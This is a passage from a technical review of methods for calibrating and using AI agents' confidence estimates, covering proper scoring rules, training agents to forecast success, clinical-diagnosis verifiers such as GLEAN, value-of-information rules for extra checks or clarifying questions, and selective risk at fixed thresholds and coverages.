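If the true probability is $p$, the expected reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest at $c = p$. A rule that makes the true probability the single best forecast is called strictly proper.

On ALFWorld, Hathidara trained the agent for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four household tasks. This required 2,880 labelled attempts, compared with GLEAN's 100, but the simulator supplies the labels automatically. The ECE across all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward. The agent solved about as many tasks as before.

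Learning the base rate explains much of this improvement too, as Hathidara points out. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. Always forecasting 5.7% would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054.

The two versions with the largest remaining errors also had a bonus that discouraged forecasts near 0 or 1. With the basic reward, this bonus moves the forecast that maximizes expected reward from $p$ to $(p + 0.2)/1.4$, so an agent with a 5.7% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating 18%. That alone would produce an error of about 0.13, close to the measured 0.115.

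Ranking also improved, with AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Training only on the output format raised it to 0.708. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But the agent had mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC did not reliably improve. It was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards.

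A similar experiment on TextWorld, a set of text games, did improve this comparison by 0.07 in the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. Each version of the reward had only one online training run, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

Training can also make other signals less reliable. In separate training on recorded runs, the AUROC of stated confidence on WebShop rose from 0.462 to 0.850, but the agent's token probabilities became misleading. After training, low average entropy, normally a sign of confidence, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.430, which is worse than chance. A developer who trains an agent this way should refit any calibrator that uses token probabilities, such as HTC.

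### Forecasts from unfinished runs

Hathidara's agent makes its forecasts while it is still working. A separate model trained on prefixes of runs can do the same. *EarlyEval* (2026), a method for shortening benchmark tests, cuts finished runs into prefixes and trains one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure. It stops a run once either classifier is confident enough.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) identifies the step where a failed run went wrong and labels a prefix as failing only if it includes that step. The paper objects to copying the final outcome to every prefix because a failed run may begin with good actions.

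The objection holds for detecting that something has already gone wrong, but not for estimating the probability of success. Suppose ten runs begin with the same sensible search, and four of them fail later. A model trained on the final outcomes correctly learns that this beginning leads to success 60% of the time. The other labels mark all ten beginnings as on track, so a model trained on them will be too optimistic if its output is read as a forecast of success.

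Copying a run's outcome to every prefix creates labels that aren't independent. One hundred runs of five steps yield 500 labelled prefixes but only 100 outcomes. Long runs also contribute more prefixes than short ones, which turned a 20% success rate per attempt into 5.7% per step in Hathidara's data. Measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint, as Lin and colleagues recommend, avoids this overweighting of long runs.

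Raghu and colleagues propose a score for the whole sequence of forecasts. They apply a strictly proper rule to the forecast at each step and add up the results with fixed weights, by default

$$w_t = \frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}.$$

In a five-step run, this score gives the first forecast five times the weight of the last, because an early misjudgement can affect every later step. The best strategy is to give the true probability of success at every step. If a step limit cuts a run off, its outcome is unknown. Counting the run as a failure is convenient, but the best forecast then becomes the probability that the agent succeeds within the step limit.

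Stopping runs early can save a moderate amount of computation. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a predictor that ends a run when the run's predicted probability of success is above 0.9 or below 0.1. On τ²-bench, it ended 45% of runs early, saved 20% of all steps, and was right about 84% of the runs it stopped. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calls, it ended 37% of runs early, saved 16% of all steps, and was right about 90% of the runs it stopped. Well-calibrated predictions beyond these thresholds should be right at least 90% of the time, so the predictor was overconfident on τ²-bench.

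High AUROC values for such predictors can be misleading, because they often come from recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two software issues that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that outputs each issue's failure rate, without using any data from the run, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but only 0.50 within either issue.

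In the large collections of repeated runs they analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compared runs of different tasks or different models. When the task and model were the same, early predictors reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. They estimate that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile only when this same-task, same-model AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

A hospital deciding whether to accept a finished diagnosis can still use the difficulty of the case as evidence. But because GLEAN's AUROC also pools runs from different patients, part of it may come from recognising which patients are hard to diagnose. The published results don't show how well GLEAN would separate a good run from a bad one on the same patient, though its success in choosing among 16 runs suggests that it can do so to some extent.

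### Learning from past runs without labels

Some developers have no labelled outcomes. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own judgements of past runs instead. Before an agent takes an action on a website, phone or command line, the method estimates whether that action will advance the task. The estimate covers only one step, so it can't replace an estimate of whether the final answer is correct, but it can prevent an irreversible mistake.

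After each run, a language model reads the complete record five times and marks each action as productive or unproductive by majority vote. The bank stores each action with its context, its result, this mark and the confidence that the judge had assigned beforehand. When the agent proposes a new action, the method retrieves the two most similar productive examples and the two most similar unproductive ones, which the judge reads before assigning a confidence. The method does not update any model's parameters.

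Zeng and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with three judge models. In all 12 combinations, it had or tied for the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC among seven methods that need no training. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded website tasks, removing the bank raised GPT-5.4's ECE from 0.176 to 0.318 and lowered its AUROC from 0.704 to 0.672. Retrieving only productive examples gave an ECE of 0.241, so including failures also improved calibration.

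The model's own marks worked nearly as well as true labels on Mind2Web, where a bank with true labels had an ECE of 0.169. On AMEX, a set of phone tasks, they produced only 61% of the improvement that true labels did.

Even so, the probabilities remained poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.32 across the 12 combinations. In one of the Mind2Web tests, only 19.4% of the actions counted as productive. If the same share applies to GPT-5.4's main results, always predicting 19.4% would give a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.21 the judge scored with the bank. Retrieving equal numbers of good and bad examples may contribute to the poor calibration, since it hides how rare the good ones are. Fitting an intercept to a few dozen true labels would probably correct most of the error.

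## Collecting more evidence when the estimate is uncertain

In the three-step example of GLEAN's calculation, the diverticulitis diagnosis ended with a probability of 0.78. A hospital with an acceptance threshold of 0.9 would send that case to a clinician. Before doing so, it could run more automated checks, which might raise the estimate above the threshold or expose an error. The hospital would then have to decide which cases to check further and how to calculate a reliable probability from the new scores.

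### GLEAN's trigger and its two checks

GLEAN measures uncertainty by the entropy of its estimate,

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. It runs extra checks when the entropy exceeds 0.5. Zhang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the trigger covers probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. With base 2, it would cover about 0.11 to 0.89. The estimate of 0.78 has a natural-log entropy of 0.53, so it just qualifies.

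GLEAN adds the best-matching guideline it hasn't used yet, and the judge rates every step against it. GLEAN then recomputes the minimum and average ratings over four guidelines instead of three. An extra guideline can lower a step's minimum but never raise it, so this check is better at finding violations than at showing that a case with a low rating is correct.

**Subtracting support for rival diagnoses.** A step can earn a high rating just because it would be sensible for almost any patient with abdominal pain. GLEAN therefore also rates each step against two guidelines for competing diagnoses. It takes the higher of these two ratings and subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of its log-odds from the log-odds of every original rating of that step. If $L$ stands for the log-odds of a rating, the correction is

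$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{original}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{rival}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

With an original rating of 0.9 and a rival rating of 0.8, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to $2.20 - 0.2 \times 1.39 = 1.92$, and the corrected rating is 0.87. A rival rating below 0.5 has negative log-odds, so subtracting it raises the rating; a rival rating of 0.2 would turn 0.9 into 0.92. This makes sense if the step rules the rival out. But the judge also answers NO to steps that are premature or skip a required check, and such a step may get a low rating against every guideline. The correction would then raise a rating that should stay low.

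In the three-step example, suppose the rival ratings are 0.7 for the history and 0.6 for the physical examination. If the CT scan fits the rival poorly (0.2), the overall estimate rises from 0.78 to 0.82. If the scan fits the rival well (0.8), the estimate falls to 0.71. The hospital would still defer in either case.

Zhang and colleagues picked the rivals at random from other diagnoses that the agent had given to patients with the same disease. A hospital can't do this, because it doesn't yet know which disease the patient has. Picking rivals this way may also make the method look better than it is, because when the agent's diagnosis was wrong, the rivals could easily include the right one, which other runs had often named. A hospital could instead use a list of conditions that doctors commonly confuse with the agent's diagnosis.

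### What the extra checks gain and cost

For the agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, the results over all three diseases were:

| Cases that get extra checks | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Model calls per case | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.118 | 0.042 | 14.0 | 78,000 |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.099 | – | 20.3 | 133,000 |
| All | 0.947 | 0.095 | 0.070 | – | – |

The trigger raised token use by 70%, to about as much as self-consistency uses with 16 runs. Self-consistency had an AUROC of only 0.837 on the same cases.

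The trigger seems to select cases well. The two checks add three guidelines to the original three, which doubles the model calls for a checked case. Calls rose by 45% on average, so the trigger probably selected around 45% of cases. Checking those cases produced 80% of the improvement in Brier score that came from checking every case. Checking a random 45% would have produced about 45% of it, because the Brier score is an average over cases.

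The two checks worked better together than either did alone. When Zhang and colleagues applied them to every case, the AUROC was 0.932 with only the added guideline, 0.930 with only the rival guidelines, and 0.947 with both. For the larger agent, the corresponding figures were 0.947, 0.948 and 0.956.

Calibration got worse when every case was checked, even though the ranking and the Brier score improved. The likely cause, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test, is that GLEAN feeds the new scores into the old calibrator. That calibrator learned its weights from the minimum over three guidelines, and the minimum over four tends to be lower. The rival guidelines also shift the ratings. If so, a stronger correction should worsen calibration more, as it did for the larger agent. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased AUROC from 0.956 to 0.960 and ECE from 0.065 to 0.111.

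The damage is less clear when only uncertain cases get the extra checks. ECE fell slightly in five of the six combinations of disease and agent, and rose in the sixth. A hospital could still protect itself by running the checks on its labelled trajectories and fitting a separate calibrator for checked cases. If it has 100 labelled cases and only 45 would trigger a check, it may do better to check all 100 to fit that calibrator.

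### When another check is worth its cost

If extra checks run only when the estimate is uncertain, they miss wrong answers that received a confident estimate. Suppose the agent settles on diverticulitis early and every later step looks consistent with that diagnosis, so GLEAN's estimate is 0.95. The entropy is 0.20, too low to trigger more checks, and the hospital accepts the diagnosis. Even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated, one in 20 such diagnoses is wrong. Checking every case also improved the ranking more than checking only the uncertain ones, so the skipped cases did contain mistakes that the checks could help find.

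Uncertainty is therefore only a rough guide to where a check is useful. Clinical decision theory uses a stricter criterion. As *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains, a test has a cost, so a clinician should order it only if the result might change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer derived from this idea. The clinician rules the disease out without testing if its probability is below the testing threshold, treats without testing if the probability is above the test-treatment threshold, and orders the test only if the probability is between the two.

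The same reasoning applies to an agent's answer. Take a case at 0.7, an acceptance threshold of 0.9, and a check that would move the estimate to either 0.93 or 0.30. If the estimates are calibrated, their average after the check must equal the estimate before it. The probability $q$ of the favourable result therefore satisfies

$$0.93\,q + 0.30\,(1-q) = 0.7, \qquad q = \frac{0.40}{0.63} \approx 0.63.$$

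So the hospital would accept the answer about 63% of the time, instead of always deferring.

The check lets 63% of answers through without a clinician's review, but it saves less than 63% of the review cost because 7% of those answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a wrong accepted answer costs ten times as much as a review and a review always finds the right answer. Without the check, the hospital pays for one review per case. With it, the expected cost of errors is $0.63 \times 0.07 \times 10 = 0.44$ reviews per case, and reviewing the remaining 37% of cases adds 0.37, for a total of 0.81. The hospital should therefore pay at most 0.19 of the cost of a review for each check.

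The same check has a different value for other starting estimates:

| Estimate before the check | After a favourable result | After an unfavourable result | Value of the check, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0 |

At 0.50, where entropy is highest, the check cannot change the decision because even a favourable result leaves the estimate below 0.9. The check is more useful at 0.95 than at 0.70, since an unfavourable result would stop the hospital from accepting a doubtful answer. This check can change the decision only for estimates between about 0.61 and 0.98. GLEAN's trigger covers 0.2 to 0.8, so it would run checks on many cases that the hospital will defer whatever the result and skip the cases around 0.9, where a check is most useful.

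A stronger check would be useful over a wider range of estimates, and a hospital may have other reasons to examine a case at 0.5, such as helping the clinician who will review it. But the trigger for collecting more evidence should at least depend on the acceptance threshold. The check's cost also matters. More model calls probably cost far less than 0.19 of a clinician's review, while a second CT scan may cost more than the full review and exposes the patient to radiation.

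Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this calculation into a general rule for agents that can question a user. Let $b$ be the agent's current beliefs, and $V(b)$ the expected utility of the best action under those beliefs. If answer $y$ to question $q$ would change the beliefs to $b_y$, and each question costs $c$, the net value of asking is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c.$$

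The agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive net value. A language model supplies all the probabilities by listing its beliefs and predicting how the user would answer under each possibility.

Dong, Hu and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best of the manually tuned alternatives, which included confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. It also needs no retuning when the penalty for asking a question changes. But the same model estimates both its current uncertainty and what a question would reveal, so an overconfident model will underestimate the value of asking.

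### Stopping once the estimate is high enough

A hospital might keep running checks until the estimate reaches 0.9 and then accept the answer. Stopping this way does not make the estimate overconfident if it is the exact posterior probability, meaning the probability that the answer is correct given all the evidence so far. The decision to stop depends only on evidence that the estimate already includes, so among all cases with an estimate of 0.93, 93% are correct, whether the evidence came from one check or five.

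de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show both this result and its limits. They repeated a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which generates 20,000 data sets under each of two hypotheses. Sampling continues until the odds reach 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the data set has 25 observations. Among data sets with the same stated odds, the two hypotheses occurred in just that ratio. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this kind of calibration for arbitrary stopping rules.

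The result depends on the data being generated the way the prior assumes. In another simulation, de Heide and Grünwald used a standard prior for the size of an effect but generated the data with one fixed effect size. The stated odds were somewhat off with a fixed number of observations and, on average, much too high when sampling stopped early.

A learned score is even further from an exact posterior. Suppose every answer in a group has a 70% chance of being correct, and a check adds no information but produces a noisy new score that exceeds 0.9 one time in ten. An exact posterior would stay at 0.7. A hospital that repeats this check up to five times and stops at the first score above 0.9 will accept 41% of the answers, and 30% of those will be wrong, not the 10% or less that one would expect from the threshold.

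GLEAN limits this problem by running its extra checks only once per case. A system that checks repeatedly should run its whole procedure, including the stopping rule, on labelled cases and calibrate the final scores from those runs. Another safeguard is to swap E-valuator's two hypotheses. Sadhuka and colleagues note that this limits the share of wrong answers accepted, instead of the share of correct answers flagged. The threshold then comes from the highest confidence that each wrong labelled run reaches, so it allows for repeated chances to stop.

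### Confidence and the benefit of another retrieval

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested what happens when an agent uses confidence to decide whether to look for more evidence. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require combining several facts, though MuSiQue is harder. For each question, Chhikara prepared three batches of passages, mixing relevant ones with distractors. Each model answered and stated its confidence before seeing any passages, then again after each batch.

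Chhikara recorded every answer, so the same trajectories could be replayed under different rules. The agent commits to its answer if confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieves the next batch of passages. If confidence is still below 0.7 after the third batch, it gives no answer. One replay used the stated confidence, and the other used a calibrated version, from a mapping fitted to labelled answers that the models gave before any retrieval. The answers and passages were identical in both replays, so any difference in results could come only from the confidence scores.

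| Model and questions | Confidence | Questions answered | Accuracy when answered | Correct answers, out of all questions | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | Stated | 99.9% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | Calibrated | 95.0% | 79.9% | 75.9% | 1.40 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | Stated | 99.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | Calibrated | 7.3% | 45.5% | 3.3% | 2.92 |

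Calibration made the accepted answers more accurate for all three models on both sets of questions. On HotpotQA, the models also gave more correct answers overall, because lower confidence led them to retrieve useful passages. They gave fewer correct answers overall on MuSiQue. Mistral retrieved nearly all the passages there and then declined to answer 93% of the questions, although 54.9% of its answers after the third batch were correct. Declining is not always a loss if a person takes over, but here the person would have to answer almost every question despite all that retrieval.

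The mapping also became less accurate as evidence came in, a problem that probably affects GLEAN's calibrator too. Before retrieval, the mapping reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.442 to 0.025. After three batches, Mistral's ECE was 0.230 with the mapping and 0.154 without it, and the other two models also had a higher ECE with the mapping. Chhikara recommends using a separate mapping for each stage or recalibrating with labels from later stages.

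Even perfectly calibrated confidence only estimates whether the current answer is right, while the decision to retrieve depends on whether the next passages will improve it. On average, 17.7% of retrievals turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 3.6% did the reverse, so nearly four in five left correctness unchanged. Chhikara didn't test whether confidence could predict which retrievals would help, so the experiment doesn't rule out some predictive value.

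The benefit of one retrieval doesn't reliably predict the benefit of the next. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points from the first batch of passages to the second, then rose by 12 to 17 points with the third. An agent that stopped because the second batch hadn't helped would have missed most of the remaining gain. The size of this jump probably depends on how Chhikara arranged the passages, and a real search engine would produce a different pattern.

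*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a simple reward that makes the missing quantity explicit. A correct answer earns 1 without retrieval and $\gamma$ after one retrieval, where $\gamma$ is below 1 to reflect the cost. Retrieval is worthwhile if

$$\gamma\, p_{\text{after}} > p_{\text{now}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an expected accuracy of 0.8 after retrieval, the agent should retrieve whenever its current probability is below 0.72. If the documents are poor and expected accuracy is only 0.5, the cutoff drops to 0.45, so no single confidence threshold suits both cases. In another test of agents that pay for evidence, *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) finds that a central bottleneck is judging when they have enough.

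### Learning from earlier checks

A system can estimate the benefit of a check from what happened in similar cases. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop or Clarify?*, do this for fact checking, where a verifier labels a claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. Their method, SEAC, decides whether to accept the label or search for more evidence by calculating

$$a_t = u_t + g_t - C.$$

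Here $u_t$ is the risk of stopping now, based on the verifier's confidence and on gaps or conflicts in the evidence. The penalty for a search, $C$, is 0.10. The expected gain $g_t$ is an average over the 20 most similar earlier cases in which SEAC searched again, with more weight on the closest matches. SEAC searches if $a_t$ exceeds 0.56 and the search budget allows it.

SEAC measures the gain from each of those earlier searches as the fall in stopping risk plus the improvement in evidence quality, minus the cost, so it can use them without checking whether they led to correct labels. On the 300 scientific claims of SciFact, accuracy was 0.607 when the rule used only stopping risk, 0.650 when it used only past experience, and 0.713 with the full rule. Replacing the similar cases with shuffled ones lowered accuracy to 0.685, so matching cases by similarity seems to help a little.

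The evidence that SEAC stops searching at the right time is weaker. It searched once for every claim in SciFact and in LIAR, a set of political statements, so its advantage there can't come from choosing which claims to investigate. It searched selectively only on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia content, averaging 0.64 searches per claim. Its accuracy on FEVER was 0.640, compared with 0.609 for the best alternative. The gain over the best alternative was statistically significant on FEVER and LIAR but not on SciFact.

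On SciFact, the search for more evidence corrected 52 wrong labels but also made 18 correct ones wrong. These counts imply a final accuracy of 0.657, not the reported 0.713, so they may come from a different run or leave out some later label changes.

Dong, Li and colleagues also compared their measure of gain with the true labels for 600 searches. Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points in the fifth of searches with the highest measured gain and fell by 4 points in the fifth with the lowest. This supports using the measure to judge whether a search helped. But SEAC calculates it after the search, so the comparison doesn't show that $g_t$ can predict the benefit beforehand.

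### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user knows the missing information. An agent told to buy a shirt may be uncertain because hundreds of shirts match the request, or because the user didn't mention a colour. More searching may help with the first problem, but the agent needs to ask the user about the second. A single confidence score doesn't show which problem the agent has.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent give one number for its confidence in the next action and another for its uncertainty about the request at each step. If the uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev tested this with five models on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half of the tasks lacked a detail. The comparison methods used a single confidence score, and their agents could also ask for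 clarification.

Matsnev scored the decision to ask by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised the average F1 from 0.39 with a standard confidence prompt to 0.68 on the ALFWorld tasks, and from 0.18 to 0.46 on the WebShop tasks. However, half of the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The share of correct decisions about whether to ask is more informative. It averaged 68% on ALFWorld, clearly better than the 50% from always asking, but only 49% on WebShop.

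Asking didn't make the agents more successful overall. Across the study's five benchmarks, including three without missing details, average task success was 28.6% with the standard prompt and 27.0% with the two numbers. Matsnev suggests that estimating uncertainty uses up reasoning that the agent needs for the task. The average difference is small enough to be chance, but one model, DeepSeek-v3.2, dropped from 54% to 23% on the modified ALFWorld tasks even though it asked questions about 93% of the incomplete requests.

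A missing detail is also not necessarily worth asking about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts that are absent from the agent's records. Optimisation software calculates how much each fact matters. If $\ell_0(x)$ is the loss from plan $x$ when the fact doesn't hold and $\ell_1(x)$ the loss when it does, the value of the fact is

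$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x), \ell_1(x)\}.$$

The value of asking a question is the loss the agent still risks under the safest plan if it doesn't ask. This value is zero when the same plan is best whatever the answer is. In one task, an ingredient's price lowered the profit from a candy recipe but left the best recipe unchanged, so asking about the price had no value for that decision.

Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. For example, one vehicle's early return time might affect the route while another's doesn't. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they targeted their questions only slightly better than if they had asked indiscriminately. Their initial plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received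 all the facts at the start.

The value of a fact can also depend on other facts. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference when the agent had only the records, but it did once the agent also knew the other missing facts. A rule that looks only one question ahead, like the one from Dong, Hu and colleagues, could stop before finding such a combination.

An agent that estimates the value of a question from simulated replies will tend to overestimate how much it will learn from a real person's answer. After a wrong plan, human operators left out the fact that would have corrected the plan in 43% of their replies, compared with only 7% for a standard simulated operator.

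## Measuring risk at a fixed threshold or coverage

However many checks a system runs, each case ends with one confidence value, and the hospital needs to know how often the answers it accepts will be wrong. It can measure this on cases whose outcome it already knows. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in case $i$, and let $Z_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ cases and an acceptance threshold $\tau$,

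$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i}(1-Z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]$ is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a deferred one. Take ten made-up cases, four of them wrong:

| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
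|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Four thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |

The strictest threshold has the highest risk. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 adds three correct answers, so the one confident error becomes a smaller share of the accepted answers. In a large sample, a stricter threshold lowers the risk as long as more confident answers are more often correct. With few cases, a single error among the most confident answers can make the stricter threshold riskier.

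A threshold can also look safe by luck. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) guards against this by rejecting a threshold unless every stricter one also meets the risk limit. In the example, with a limit of 20%, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7 would pass on their own, but 0.9 fails. The rule therefore leaves only thresholds above 0.91, which accept at most two cases.

### Fixing the confidence or fixing the coverage

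A hospital that accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 has fixed the threshold, and its clinicians' workload depends on how many cases fall below it. If the clinicians can review only half of the cases, the hospital may prefer to fix the coverage, which is the share of cases where it accepts the answer. It then ranks the cases by confidence and accepts the answers for the top half, whatever their confidence.

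GLEAN's main risk figure, Risk@0.5, is the risk at a fixed coverage. It is the error rate in the most confident half of cases, so the 0.5 is a share of cases, not a confidence of 50%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies when a system should decline to judge a scientific claim, also reports risk at fixed coverages, of 80% and 90%.

Recalibration can change the risk at a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change the risk at a fixed coverage if the cases stay in the same order of confidence. The average confidence in the ten cases is 0.70, but only 60% of the answers are right. Halving the odds for every case lowers the average to 0.59 and keeps the order.

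| Rule | Before: coverage, risk | After: coverage, risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.9 | 30%, 33% | 10%, 0% |
| Confidence at least 0.8 | 50%, 20% | 30%, 33% |
| Confidence at least 0.7 | 60%, 17% | 40%, 25% |
| Confidence at least 0.5 | 80%, 25% | 60%, 17% |
| Most confident half | 50%, 20% | 50%, 20% |

Every row with a fixed confidence threshold changes, some for the better and some for the worse. The last row can't change, because the same five cases still rank highest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that order-preserving calibration does little for the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Improving that trade-off requires a score that ranks the cases better.

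In GLEAN's results with one guideline and the 7B agent, fitting the calibrator removed most of the calibration error but barely changed Risk@0.5, which rose from 0.2367 to 0.2378 (from 213 to 214 errors among 900 accepted trajectories).

The risk at a fixed confidence threshold changes when calibration changes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 on such predictions would probably accept a large share of failures. The researchers also found that agents discriminated better between successes and failures when they judged a task before attempting it than in a standard review afterwards, and that asking them to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Comparing methods at fixed coverage rewards better discrimination, while comparing them at fixed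 confidence also rewards better calibration, so the two comparisons could favour different methods.

### The floor set by base accuracy

A verifier can only choose among the answers that the agent has given. Let $A$ be the base accuracy and $C$ the coverage. Of $N$ cases, $AN$ are correct and the hospital accepts $CN$. Even if every correct answer is among those it accepts, the correct share of the accepted answers is at most $A/C$, so

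$$\text{risk} \ge 1 - \frac{A}{C}.$$

If coverage is no higher than base accuracy, the floor is zero. In the ten cases, base accuracy is 60%. At 80% coverage the floor is $1 - 0.6/0.8 = 25\%$, which equals the risk in the table, so a better ranking could not have lowered it. At 60% coverage the floor is zero, so the 17% risk comes entirely from ranking a wrong answer too high.

With 35% accuracy and 50% coverage, the risk is at least 30%. Out of 100 cases, the agent answers only 35 correctly and the hospital accepts 50, so at least 15 of the accepted answers must be wrong. To bring the risk down to 5%, the hospital could accept at most $0.35/0.95 \approx 37\%$ of cases.

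Even this floor is optimistic, because it assumes a verifier that distinguishes every correct answer from every wrong one. If two patients have identical records but different diseases, nothing in the trajectory can separate the right diagnosis from the wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot define a selective classifier's gap as the difference between its accuracy and that of a perfect verifier at each coverage, and they list this unavoidable noise as one cause of the gap.

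### Why GLEAN's risk on pancreatitis stays high

In GLEAN, a higher AUROC does not always come with a lower Risk@0.5. With three guidelines, no extra checks and the 7B agent, AUROC was higher on diverticulitis than on cholecystitis (0.957 compared with 0.893), but so was risk (0.167 compared with 0.099). On pancreatitis, with extra checks on uncertain cases, AUROC exceeded 0.9 for both agents, but risk was still 0.334 for the 7B agent and 0.283 for the 30B one.

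Low base accuracy would explain this. Zhang and colleagues report that half of all trajectories were correct but don't give the accuracy for each disease, so the following is inferred from their figures. The floor formula gives a lower limit on that accuracy. If 28.3% of the accepted half was wrong, 71.7% was right, so at least 36% of all the 30B agent's pancreatitis diagnoses were correct. For the 7B agent, the limit is about a third.

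A rough estimate requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong answers, on a suitable scale, follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.906, the 30B agent's value on pancreatitis, then implies a different risk for each base accuracy:

| Base accuracy | Floor at 50% coverage | Risk@0.5 implied by an AUROC of 0.906 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 37% |
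| 41% | 18% | 28% |
| 50% | 0% | 18% |
| 60% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 2% |

The reported 28.3% fits an accuracy of about 41%. The same calculation gives about 53% for diverticulitis and 59% for cholecystitis. Weighted by the number of trajectories, the three estimates average 51%, close to the 50% that Zhang and colleagues set by design, so the assumption must be roughly right. For the 7B agent, the estimate on pancreatitis is 36%.

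On this reading, the floor accounts for about 18 of the 30B agent's 28 percentage points of risk and about 28 of the 7B agent's 33 points. A better verifier could remove only the rest. To reduce risk below the floor, the hospital would have to accept fewer pancreatitis diagnoses or use a more accurate agent.

The table also shows that a Risk@0.5 figure doesn't transfer well to another hospital. If the agent there were right about pancreatitis 80% of the time and GLEAN ranked its answers equally well, the risk would be around 2% instead of 28%.

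A hospital with one threshold for all diseases would also accept a different share of cases for each disease. With three guidelines and no extra checks, the most confident halves for each of the three diseases contained 135 errors among the 30B agent's 901 accepted trajectories. When Zhang and colleagues ranked all diseases together, the most confident half contained 114 errors among 900. Under the common ranking, the verifier accepts fewer pancreatitis diagnoses and more of the others, which lowers the overall risk and leaves more pancreatitis patients to clinicians.

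### How much the risk figures could vary by chance

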